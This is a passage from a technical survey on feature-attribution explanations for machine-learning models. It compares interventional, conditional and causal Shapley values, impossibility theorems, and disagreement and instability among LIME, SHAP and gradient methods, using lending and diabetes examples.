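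| Known features | Interventional $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds after the other. In the interventional column, $x_1$ adds nothing in either order and scores 0, while $x_2$ adds 0.5 in both and scores 0.5. In the conditional column, each feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so conditional SHAP gives both a score of 0.25, even though the model never uses $x_1$.

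Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this is a mistake. They separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The characteristics may influence one another, but the numbers are the only causes of the output. An analyst can change $x_1$ and leave $x_2$ alone, however strongly the two are correlated in real people, and averaging over such edits gives exactly $v_{\text{int}}$. On this view, Kernel SHAP's "approximation" was already the right quantity, and bringing it closer to the conditional version makes it worse.

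*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) takes $v(S)$ to be the best guess at the model's output by someone who knows only the features in $S$. She would use the correlations between features, so if she knew that an applicant had a high income, she wouldn't guess his savings by picking another applicant at random. Kernel SHAP does fill in missing features at random, and replacing it with this method, conditional SHAP, can reverse the sign of an attribution. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of people's bank transactions. For one customer, conditional SHAP gave one group of related features the largest increase in risk of any group, and Kernel SHAP gave the same group the largest decrease.

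Both papers report experiments in which their preferred version is more accurate, but these experiments can't settle the argument because each defines the correct scores as the ones its preferred version is meant to compute. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct score to be a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what interventional SHAP gives for such models. Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional values as correct.

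A better argument against the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where filling in features at random can produce a husband who has never married. A model has learned nothing about such people, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much harm this does, using an outlier detector whose correct explanations they knew. Each record had 20 features. In normal records the features were all near 0 or all near 1, and in outliers the first five were at the opposite end from the other fifteen. Those five should therefore get the five highest scores. Interventional SHAP got this wrong for about a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds when it had more.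 Conditional SHAP was wrong far less often. Interventional SHAP mixes features from different records, which creates the same kind of mismatch that the detector was trained to find.

Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 percent of people, but the interventional score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks. Which kind of score is right depends on what one wants to know. Janzing and colleagues would call the zero correct if the network no longer uses the field for sex. But the decisions are almost the same as before, presumably because other features carry the same information, so the zero would badly mislead a regulator who cares about who gets turned down.

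That defence of the zero doesn't always apply. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work on models that rely only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for every realistic input. Their designers changed how the models behaved on unrealistic inputs, and the interventional score for race disappeared, even though the models still read that field and used nothing else in decisions about real people.

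Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They think an applicant who was refused a loan needs interventional scores, since changing a field that the model ignores will not help her. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with average values, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional scores. This was nearly inevitable, because for logistic regression the interventional score is the change in log odds from replacing a feature with its average. But the applicant cares about that change, and conditional scores can lead her to work on features that aren't in the model. In another test, they trained a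 linear model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index (BMI). Conditional SHAP still gave BMI credit, because it is correlated with features that the model did use.

Interventional SHAP therefore looks like the better choice for explaining what the model does with its inputs, as long as the model behaves sensibly on the odd inputs the method creates. But its scores can be wrong about that too.

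### One score, opposite behaviour

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. They constructed classifiers in which irrelevant features get larger SHAP scores than relevant ones. The problem doesn't depend on correlations or impossible inputs. It can occur with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

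| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | 4 | 0 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |

At the input $(1,1)$ the output is 1. Because $x_1=1$ guarantees this output, $x_2$ is irrelevant, while flipping $x_1$ changes the output to 0. Yet the SHAP score is 0 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. The average output is 1.5, so learning $x_1$ first lowers the expected output by 0.5. Learning it after $x_2$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so the two effects cancel. The score for $x_2$ comes entirely from inputs with $x_1=0$, even though $x_1=1$ here.

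The SHAP score compares this input with the average input, and $x_2=1$ lowers the output on average. But a person who asks which features mattered to her own result is unlikely to have that comparison in mind.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result about this kind of failure. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

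- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the background data.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Interventional SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained. Conditional SHAP lacks linearity when features are correlated. The model $f=x_2$ is the sum of the functions 0 and $x_2$, so linearity would require a score of 0 for $x_1$, but conditional SHAP gives it 0.25. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to conditional SHAP on correlated data.

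To see why the two properties cause trouble, imagine two lending models that use only debt. By linearity, the score for debt is the same as it would be in a model with no other features. By completeness, that score is the model's output minus its average output. Suppose every applicant in the background data owes less than £10,000, and both models put the risk for all of them at 40 percent. For larger debts the models differ:

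| Debt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £11,000 | 60% | 64% |
| £12,000 | 62% | 62% |
| £13,000 | 64% | 60% |

An applicant who owes £12,000 gets a score of 62 − 40 = 22 points from both models. If she owed £1,000 less, Model A would lower her estimated risk and Model B would raise it. Nobody could tell from the score which model had assessed her.

Theorem 3.3 extends this to any two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near the applicant's value. A user sees the attribution scores and has to decide which of the two responses the model has. Call her lowest chance of being right, over all the models with one response, the specificity of her method. Her lowest chance of being right over all the models with the other response is its sensitivity. However she reads the scores,

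$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem applies only if the background data include some values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to behave in either way within that range and to bend differently outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and SHAP gives the right answer for them. The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that a user who knows nothing else about her model has no guarantee that SHAP will do better than a coin toss, though it may still do better on a typical model.

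Bilodeau and colleagues give reasons to think that the bad cases are common. One is a calculation with curves of the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$. For $n=2$ and $x=1$, with background data in which $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.6, the score is $0.4a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. When $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, the score is negative even though the curve is rising. If $a$ follows a standard Gaussian, the signs disagree in this way for about 30 percent of the curves.

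They also ran experiments on five tables of data, such as credit approvals and the chemistry of wines, and three collections of images. For each they trained ten neural networks and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. This showed whether raising the feature raises the output and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict these results from attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method did badly on the images. Nobody had designed these networks to fool SHAP, though the networks for the tables were small, so the results may not carry over to every model.

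The mistake has practical consequences. Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules of cancer trials, and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a value near zero does not establish that a rule has no effect.

Gradients reliably predict the effect of very small changes, since that is what a gradient measures. For larger changes, it is safer to make the change and run the model. The applicant who wants to know the effect of owing £1,000 less needs only one more run. Broader questions need more. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a 5 percent change in ten pixels of an image could move the output by more than 1 percent, for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90 percent of the time,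 with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

### Features that correct other features

Running the model again can show exactly how it responds, and still say nothing about whether a change would help the person. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate the difference with a patient who ignores instructions and eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Her blood glucose is

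$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in her breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if she has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and one breakfast has no effect on whether someone is diabetic. A doctor who knows only what the patient ate should therefore put the probability of diabetes at 15 percent, whatever the answer. But if the doctor also knows that her glucose is 130, breakfast matters a great deal:

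| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes when glucose is 130 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 87% |
| 60 | 21% |
| 80 | 1% |

A glucose reading of 130 is unremarkable after a large breakfast, but after a small one, diabetes is the more likely explanation. For a given glucose reading, an accurate model therefore has to lower its estimated probability of diabetes as carbohydrate intake rises, and a faithful explanation has to show this. For a patient with a glucose of 130 and a carbohydrate intake of 80, the conditional Shapley value of breakfast is −8 percentage points. Someone who took this as a fact about health would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

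Carbohydrate is a suppressor here, a feature that improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose, so among people with the same glucose reading, those who ate less are more likely to be diabetic, even though diabetes and breakfast size are unrelated in the population as a whole. In causal inference, a variable with two causes, such as glucose, is called a collider, and the false association is called collider bias.

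Interventional SHAP doesn't help, because the model's estimate falls when an analyst enters a larger breakfast and leaves the glucose reading unchanged. The score correctly describes the model, and the error comes from treating it as a description of the disease.

Collider bias can also give a real cause a score with the wrong sign. In another of Martin and Haufe's simulations, a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes and also directly raises two measures of blood sugar. Conventional Shapley values give high BMI a negative score because it can account for high blood sugar without diabetes. A patient could easily read this score as a reason not to lose weight.

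### Shapley values with a causal graph

The breakfast score looks absurd only to someone who already knows that breakfast doesn't prevent diabetes. A causal graph puts this kind of knowledge in a form that a method can use. It has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, here from breakfast to glucose and from diabetes to glucose.

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, are one of several ways to add a causal graph to Shapley values. They fill in the missing features by working out how these would respond if someone changed the known ones in the real world. Eating more would raise a patient's glucose, for example, but changing her glucose directly would not alter what she had eaten. Interventional SHAP leaves out these effects of one feature on another. But causal Shapley values still explain the model's output, and Martin and Haufe find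 that breakfast keeps its negative score.

Jung and colleagues' do-Shapley (2022) explains the outcome itself instead of the model's output. *Asymmetric Shapley values* proposes adding features only in an order that puts causes before their effects. The original version of this second method explains a model's output, and Martin and Haufe adapt it to explain the outcome.

Their own method, cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), treats the feature being scored differently from the others. It observes that feature and sets the others by intervention:

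$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb E\bigl[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[Y\mid do(S)\bigr]$$

The notation $do(S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ by hand, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The score for $X_j$ is the average of $I_{do(S)}(X_j)$ over all groups $S$ of other features, with the usual Shapley weights. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose to 130, the reading would carry no information about breakfast or diabetes. Knowing about breakfast would then not change what the reading suggests about diabetes, so breakfast's score is zero.

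For the patient with a glucose of 130 and a carbohydrate intake of 80, the probability of diabetes is 14 points below the average of 15 percent. If the model is as accurate as possible, the methods give these scores in percentage points:

| Method | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | −8 | −6 |
| Causal Shapley | −18 | +4 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, adapted | 0 | −14 |
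| cc-Shapley | 0 | −6 |

Only do-Shapley measures whether changing a feature would change the outcome. Its zeros are correct, since in this example neither eating less nor lowering the patient's glucose would cure her diabetes. But they are useless for diagnosis, where glucose is the most informative thing a doctor can measure. The −6 from cc-Shapley reflects that information, but it is not the effect of changing her glucose. Even a score computed with a correct causal graph can therefore mislead a reader who assumes it measures a causal effect.

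Removing the bias has three drawbacks. The cc-Shapley scores add up to −6 instead of −14, so they no longer account for the whole prediction. They also describe the best possible predictor of the outcome, which may differ from the model the lender or hospital actually uses. Finally, the method requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a group of other features, which becomes impractical as features are added.

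The biggest drawback is that the method needs a causal graph. Data alone generally can't determine which variables cause which, so someone has to supply expert knowledge or extra assumptions. Martin and Haufe recovered graphs automatically in an experiment with 3,000 simulated systems, but those systems had the linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise that their algorithm requires. Their method also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, which they admit is usually an oversimplification.

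One test of cc-Shapley used real measurements of eight proteins and a published causal graph to explain the level of a protein called PKA. Considered alone, a high level of another protein, PKC, is associated with slightly more PKA. Conventional Shapley values for high PKC were mixed or even negative, while cc-Shapley values stayed positive. This fits the theory, but the experiment had no independent measure of the correct scores.

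### From a faithful explanation to a scientific claim

Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics now train accurate models on their data, explain them with methods such as SHAP, and treat the explanations as discoveries about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. A scientist establishes reliability by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. She never examines how the real process produces its outcomes, so she can't tell whether the model works in the same way. A more detailed explanation doesn't help, because even an account of the individual computations inside a neural network describes only the network.

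The breakfast model, for example, predicts diabetes as well as the two measurements allow, and it does so by using breakfast in a way that doesn't correspond to anything in the disease.

Some philosophers hold that a good enough record of prediction justifies believing a model. Oh and Jin accept this for the model's predictions, so a doctor can be justified in trusting the diabetes estimate without knowing how the model arrived at it. They deny that the same record justifies a claim about the mechanism that produces the outcomes, because a model can predict outcomes from features that correlate with them but don't cause them.

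Whether a highly reliable model must contain the real mechanism depends on what it can predict. A model that correctly predicted the result of every possible intervention, such as changing a patient's diet or weight, would contain the relevant causal facts. But ordinary test data record what happened when nobody intervened, so scientists would have to carry out interventions to find out whether a model had this ability. Interventions are one of the kinds of outside evidence that Oh and Jin say a claim about mechanism needs. The others are independent theory, results from similar systems that scientists already understand, and mechanisms that already have experimental support.

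Oh and Jin do allow a weaker use of explanations, to suggest how a process might work. But scores alone don't show whether a feature plays a part in the process or just happens to be predictive in the training data, so a scientist still needs some theory, related evidence or possible experiment before treating a high score as a hypothesis worth pursuing.

Chen and colleagues tested how well SHAP can do this job. Using real measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a linear model that tends to pick out a few genes from each correlated group, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. Interventional SHAP found more of the 40 than a random ranking would have, and conditional SHAP found more still. Conditional SHAP can give credit to features that the model doesn't use, which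 helped here because the model may use a correlated gene in place of the one that affects the response. A biologist with real patients would still have to test the genes in the laboratory to learn which ones affect the response, but she could use the ranking to choose which to test first.

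## Different faithful explanations of the same model

A lender that uses SHAP to explain why it refused a loan may give late payments as the main reason. If it used LIME, gradients, or a second run of SHAP, it might give debt instead, even though the model and the application are the same. This is multiplicity, the second problem on Lakkaraju and Bastani's list, in which several explanations are equally valid by the chosen standard. Retraining can also change the explanation, but it produces a different model.

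### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 routinely applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy pushed towards or against refusal. The data scientists didn't expect the scores to match, since LIME produces coefficients and SHAP produces shares of the output. They compared the top features, their order and their signs.

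Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the $k$ highest-scoring features of each explanation, ignoring signs when ranking:

- Feature agreement is the share of the $k$ features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

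The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, apply to a set of features that the user picks. Rank correlation runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

The researchers then trained models on COMPAS records, the standard German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applications, and news articles, and used a ready-made image classifier. They explained the predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. For each explanation, they drew enough samples that adding more made little difference, so random noise doesn't explain their findings.

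For a neural network with the seven COMPAS features, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement on the top five was better, but it would be high even by chance, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, and random sets share 71 percent on average. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has twenty features, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs of methods had fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position in both lists. Results for images were mixed. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions of a picture, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

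*XALIGN* (2026) finds the same mixture on German Credit. Two versions of SHAP and LIME show similar patterns for the length and size of the loan, but they sometimes differ on the direction or size of the effect for a given range of values.

To study how people choose when explanation methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, in 7.0 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, another third were that one explanation matched their intuition, and 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements at work,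 seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity.

Intuition is a poor way to choose between equally faithful explanations. People ask for explanations partly to find out whether a model is doing something unreasonable, so someone who keeps the explanation that looks more reasonable will tend to discard the evidence they were looking for.

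### One kind of fit in different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, traced the disagreement to its source. They showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple function $g$ to the black box $f$ near the input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

$G$ is the family of weighted sums, $\xi$ is a random alteration of the input, and $Z$ is the distribution $\xi$ is drawn from, which defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ on the altered input. It can compare either their outputs or their slopes. If it compares slopes, the best-fitting weights are averages of gradients.

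| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly close to the original | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Original plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Original plus random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × Input | Original scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Original scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Features switched on and off, smaller changes weighted more | Outputs |
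| Kernel SHAP | Features switched on and off, Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched at a time | Outputs |

Changing one method's settings can also change its scores. For the earlier table of predicted risks for each combination of known features, the SHAP scores were 18 for late payments, 16 for debt and 8 for income. LIME can fit a weighted sum to the same eight predictions. If its width $\sigma$ is very small, only the variants with a single feature switched off count, and the scores are 24, 22 and 10. If $\sigma$ is very large, all eight predictions count equally, and the scores are 18, 16 and 7.5.

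The framework also predicts which methods should agree. SmoothGrad approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks, and Integrated Gradients approaches Gradient × Input as the range of scaling factors shrinks towards 1. In the tests on COMPAS and German Credit, the methods within each pair consistently agreed, while methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. Agreement between methods that fit similar neighbourhoods is therefore weak evidence for their explanations.

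Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood. Let

$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\max_{x}\ell(f,g,0,x)$$

be the worst error, over all possible inputs, of the simple function whose worst error is smallest. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $d(f,G)$. The proof is short. No simple function has a worst error below $d(f,G)$, so the explanation must be at least that wrong at some input, and any neighbourhood that includes this input will do.

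For example, suppose a model outputs $|x|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Near $x=0.5$, the line $g(x)=x$ matches the model exactly. The best single line for the whole range is the constant 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees that $g$ is off by at least 0.5 somewhere, and at $x=-1$ it is off by 2.

The theorem's bad neighbourhood may be far from any input the user cares about, so an experiment by Han and colleagues is better evidence of the practical problem. They trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy and explained 100 of its predictions with several methods. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the output. When they set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the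 plain gradient did best.

One proposed minimum requirement for choosing between methods is that if the black box is itself a weighted sum, the explanation should recover its weights. With continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet this requirement. The other five methods do not, because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Methods that only switch features on and off can also miss a feature. The model $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ outputs 0 at both $x=1$ and $x=0$, so switching $x$ off at $x=1$ changes nothing and $x$ gets a score of zero, even though the output depends only on $x$.

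### Methods that answer different questions

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, take the opposite view of the simplest case, a weighted sum. They think an ideal method would score each feature in proportion to its weight times its value, and they consider plain gradients unsuitable for measuring what a feature contributed. They think methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and much less because some are better than others.

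To see how far this goes, suppose that the lender's model is a weighted sum:

$$\text{risk}=8+4\times\text{debt}+15\times\text{late payments}-0.8\times\text{income}$$

Money is in thousands of pounds and risk is in percentage points. The refused applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000, has made two late payments, and has a predicted risk of 62 percent. The average applicant earns £40,000, owes £8,000, has made 0.8 late payments, and has a predicted risk of 20 percent.

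| Method | Late payments | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 15 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Gradient × Input | 30 | 48 | −24 |
| SHAP | 18 | 16 | 8 |

Every number here is exactly right, but the methods give different main reasons for the refusal and differ on whether the applicant's income helped her. The gradient measures the effect on her risk of one more late payment or one more thousand pounds. Gradient × Input compares her with someone with no income, debt or late payments, so her income lowers the risk. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, who earns £10,000 more, so her income raises the risk.

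Koenen and Wright found the same pattern with a neural network trained on simulated data. One feature had an average value of 2 and a weight of 1. Its average contribution was about 2 when measured from zero and about 0 when measured from the feature's own average. A feature can therefore look important or irrelevant depending on the baseline, the input used for comparison.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a difference between two methods is informative only if the methods were computing the same thing. Their protocol for finding out has four steps:

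1. Check that both methods explain the same output (a probability, say, and not its logarithm) and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a version that uses many more samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps have not accounted for it.

The comparison of Gradient × Input with SHAP ends at step 2 because their baselines differ. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly attributes disagreement to how methods fill in missing features and treat interactions, and it looks for regions of the input space where explanations still agree. Step 2 can also matter within a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers covered parts of an image with a grey square, and the area that appeared important shifted with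 the size of the square.

This reply explains much of the apparent contradiction but helps less with deciding what to tell the applicant. Two methods that pass the protocol's first three steps compute nearly the same quantity, so the protocol will seldom find a real disagreement. The lender still has to decide which comparison to show the applicant. The participants in Krishna and colleagues' study mostly treated the methods as competing answers to one question, and someone who does that will get whichever comparison the software makes by default.

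### One method that disagrees with itself

Step 3 of the protocol matters because SHAP can give different explanations of the same prediction. To save time, people often run Kernel SHAP with a random sample of 100 rows as its background data, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of redrawing this sample. They kept the trained model fixed, ran SHAP five times on each case, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

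The most striking results came from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset with ten features for each of 45,000 borrowers and a record of who fell seriously behind on payments. For one neural network, an FT-Transformer, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs. For 67.7 percent of borrowers, the five runs did not all produce the same top feature. Each run had enough computation to cover every combination of the ten features, so the variation likely came from the choice of 100 background borrowers. The top feature varied much less on German Credit, where it differed in 4.4 percent of pairs.

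The usual way to check for such variation is to compute the straight-line distance between two lists of scores:

$$D(\phi,\phi')=\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

By this measure hardly anything had changed, and the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to zero. But suppose three features score 0.050, 0.048 and 0.045 in one run, and 0.047, 0.050 and 0.046 in the next. The distance is only 0.004, yet the main reason for the decision has changed from the first feature to the second. The threshold was also generous. Hwang and colleagues based it on the distance between random ways of sharing out a total score of 0.4, which gives about 0.125 for ten features.

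Explanations can vary between runs even when the prediction is confident. For one German applicant, the network predicted a 94 percent probability of bad credit risk, yet two of the five runs had no top-three features in common. This case was unusual. For the median applicant, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

An analyst can make the scores more repeatable with k-means, an algorithm that sorts the background data into 100 clusters and replaces each cluster with a typical point. The clusters, and therefore the scores, are nearly the same in every run. But averaging the model's outputs over typical points can give a different result from averaging them over people. Suppose a model adds 30 points of risk for debts above £10,000, and one cluster contains people who owe £4,000, £5,000 and £12,000. Their average debt is £7,000, which the version of k-means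 that Hwang and colleagues used rounds to the nearest value in the data, £5,000. The model adds nothing for a debt of £5,000, but it adds an average of 10 points for the three real people, and this error recurs in every run.

To measure the effect, they compared each run with SHAP scores computed from the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those found with the full data in 89 percent of comparisons when the background data came from k-means, and in 6 percent when it was a random sample. Hwang and colleagues prefer to describe the k-means scores as answers to a different question, since the background data is different. That is technically right, but few people who use k-means to speed up SHAP mean to ask a different question.

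### Many ways to be accepted

Counterfactual explanations multiply without any randomness. With the weighted-sum model, the refused applicant has to lose 12 points to get down to the lender's limit of 50 percent, and any of these changes would be enough:

- an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000;
- a debt of £9,000 instead of £12,000;
- one late payment instead of two;
- an income of £35,000 and a debt of £10,000.

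All four are true, and anyone with access to the model can confirm them by running it. They would still lead her to do different things. She might be able to pay off £3,000, but she can't undo a late payment and would have to wait until it was more than two years old.

The usual advice is to report the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how one measures size. In pounds, £3,000 of debt is a smaller change than £15,000 of income. But if debts typically vary by £3,000 between applicants and incomes by £20,000, the debt change is larger relative to the usual variation. Some methods instead change as few features as possible, while others look for a combination of values that real applicants have. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that counterfactual methods can give widely different results, particularly when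 they optimise for different standards. In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), ten algorithms returned widely varying counterfactuals for one applicant in Australian credit data.

Having several counterfactuals can help the applicant, as Wachter and colleagues argued, and a developer looking for faults in a model will also learn more from ten than from one. The variety becomes a problem when the applicant sees only one counterfactual, chosen by someone else.

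### Repeated runs and intervals

Run-to-run variation is the easiest of these problems to treat. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs together. Their report on the German applicant includes the following:

| Feature | Median score | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
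| Credit history | 0.038 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

A loan officer who saw this would know not to name a single main reason. Five runs for one decision would take less than a minute, since a run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower.

More background data also helps. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the sample from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49 to 19 percent. Averaging several runs has the same effect, because SHAP scores are averages over the background rows. If each run covers every combination of features, averaging five runs with 100 rows each gives exactly the same scores as one run with all 500 rows.

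Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, attach an interval to each score instead. Their BayesLIME and BayesSHAP treat the black box's output on a variant $z$ as a weighted sum plus an error:

$$f(z)=\phi^{\top}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

The weights $\phi$ are the scores, and $\pi_x(z)$ sets how much each variant counts, as in LIME or Kernel SHAP. Bayes' rule then gives each score a probability distribution centred on the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP score. A 95 percent credible interval shows how much the score might move with more variants.

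The same calculation tells the user how many more variants she needs. If she has already used $S$ of them and wants 95 percent intervals, the number still to draw is

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

where $s^2$ is the average weighted squared error so far, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight, and $W$ is the margin she will accept on either side of a score. (Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but their derivation sets it to 1.96 standard deviations, which is half the width.) With $s^2=0.02$, $\bar\pi=0.5$ and 200 variants already drawn, a margin of 0.05 takes another 46. Halving the margin takes another 783.

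The intervals were tested by computing them from 100 variants and counting how often they contained the score computed from 10,000. Ideally, they would contain it 95 percent of the time. On German Credit, they did so 96.9 percent of the time for BayesLIME and 89.6 percent for BayesSHAP. Across all the datasets tested, the rate ranged from 87.9 to 98.4 percent.

These are good results, but the intervals measure only the uncertainty about the best weighted sum in a given neighbourhood. They do not cover the choice of neighbourhood. For $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ at $x=1$, every variant outputs 0, so BayesLIME would give the only feature a score of zero with an interval of almost no width. Similarly, if a lender draws 100 background rows once and computes all its intervals from them, the intervals won't include the variation that Hwang and colleagues found between samples.

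### Averaging across methods

If averaging runs works, why not average methods? *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposed this, with an argument borrowed from machine learning, where averaging several models often improves predictions. Let $T$ be the true explanation, $E_1,\dots,E_n$ the explanations from $n$ methods, and $\bar E$ their average. Then

$$\lVert\bar E-T\rVert^2=\frac1n\sum_i\lVert E_i-T\rVert^2-\frac1n\sum_i\lVert E_i-\bar E\rVert^2$$

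The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the methods' typical squared error, and the second is how much they disagree. The average therefore has a lower squared error than the typical method unless they all agree, though it can still be worse than the best one.

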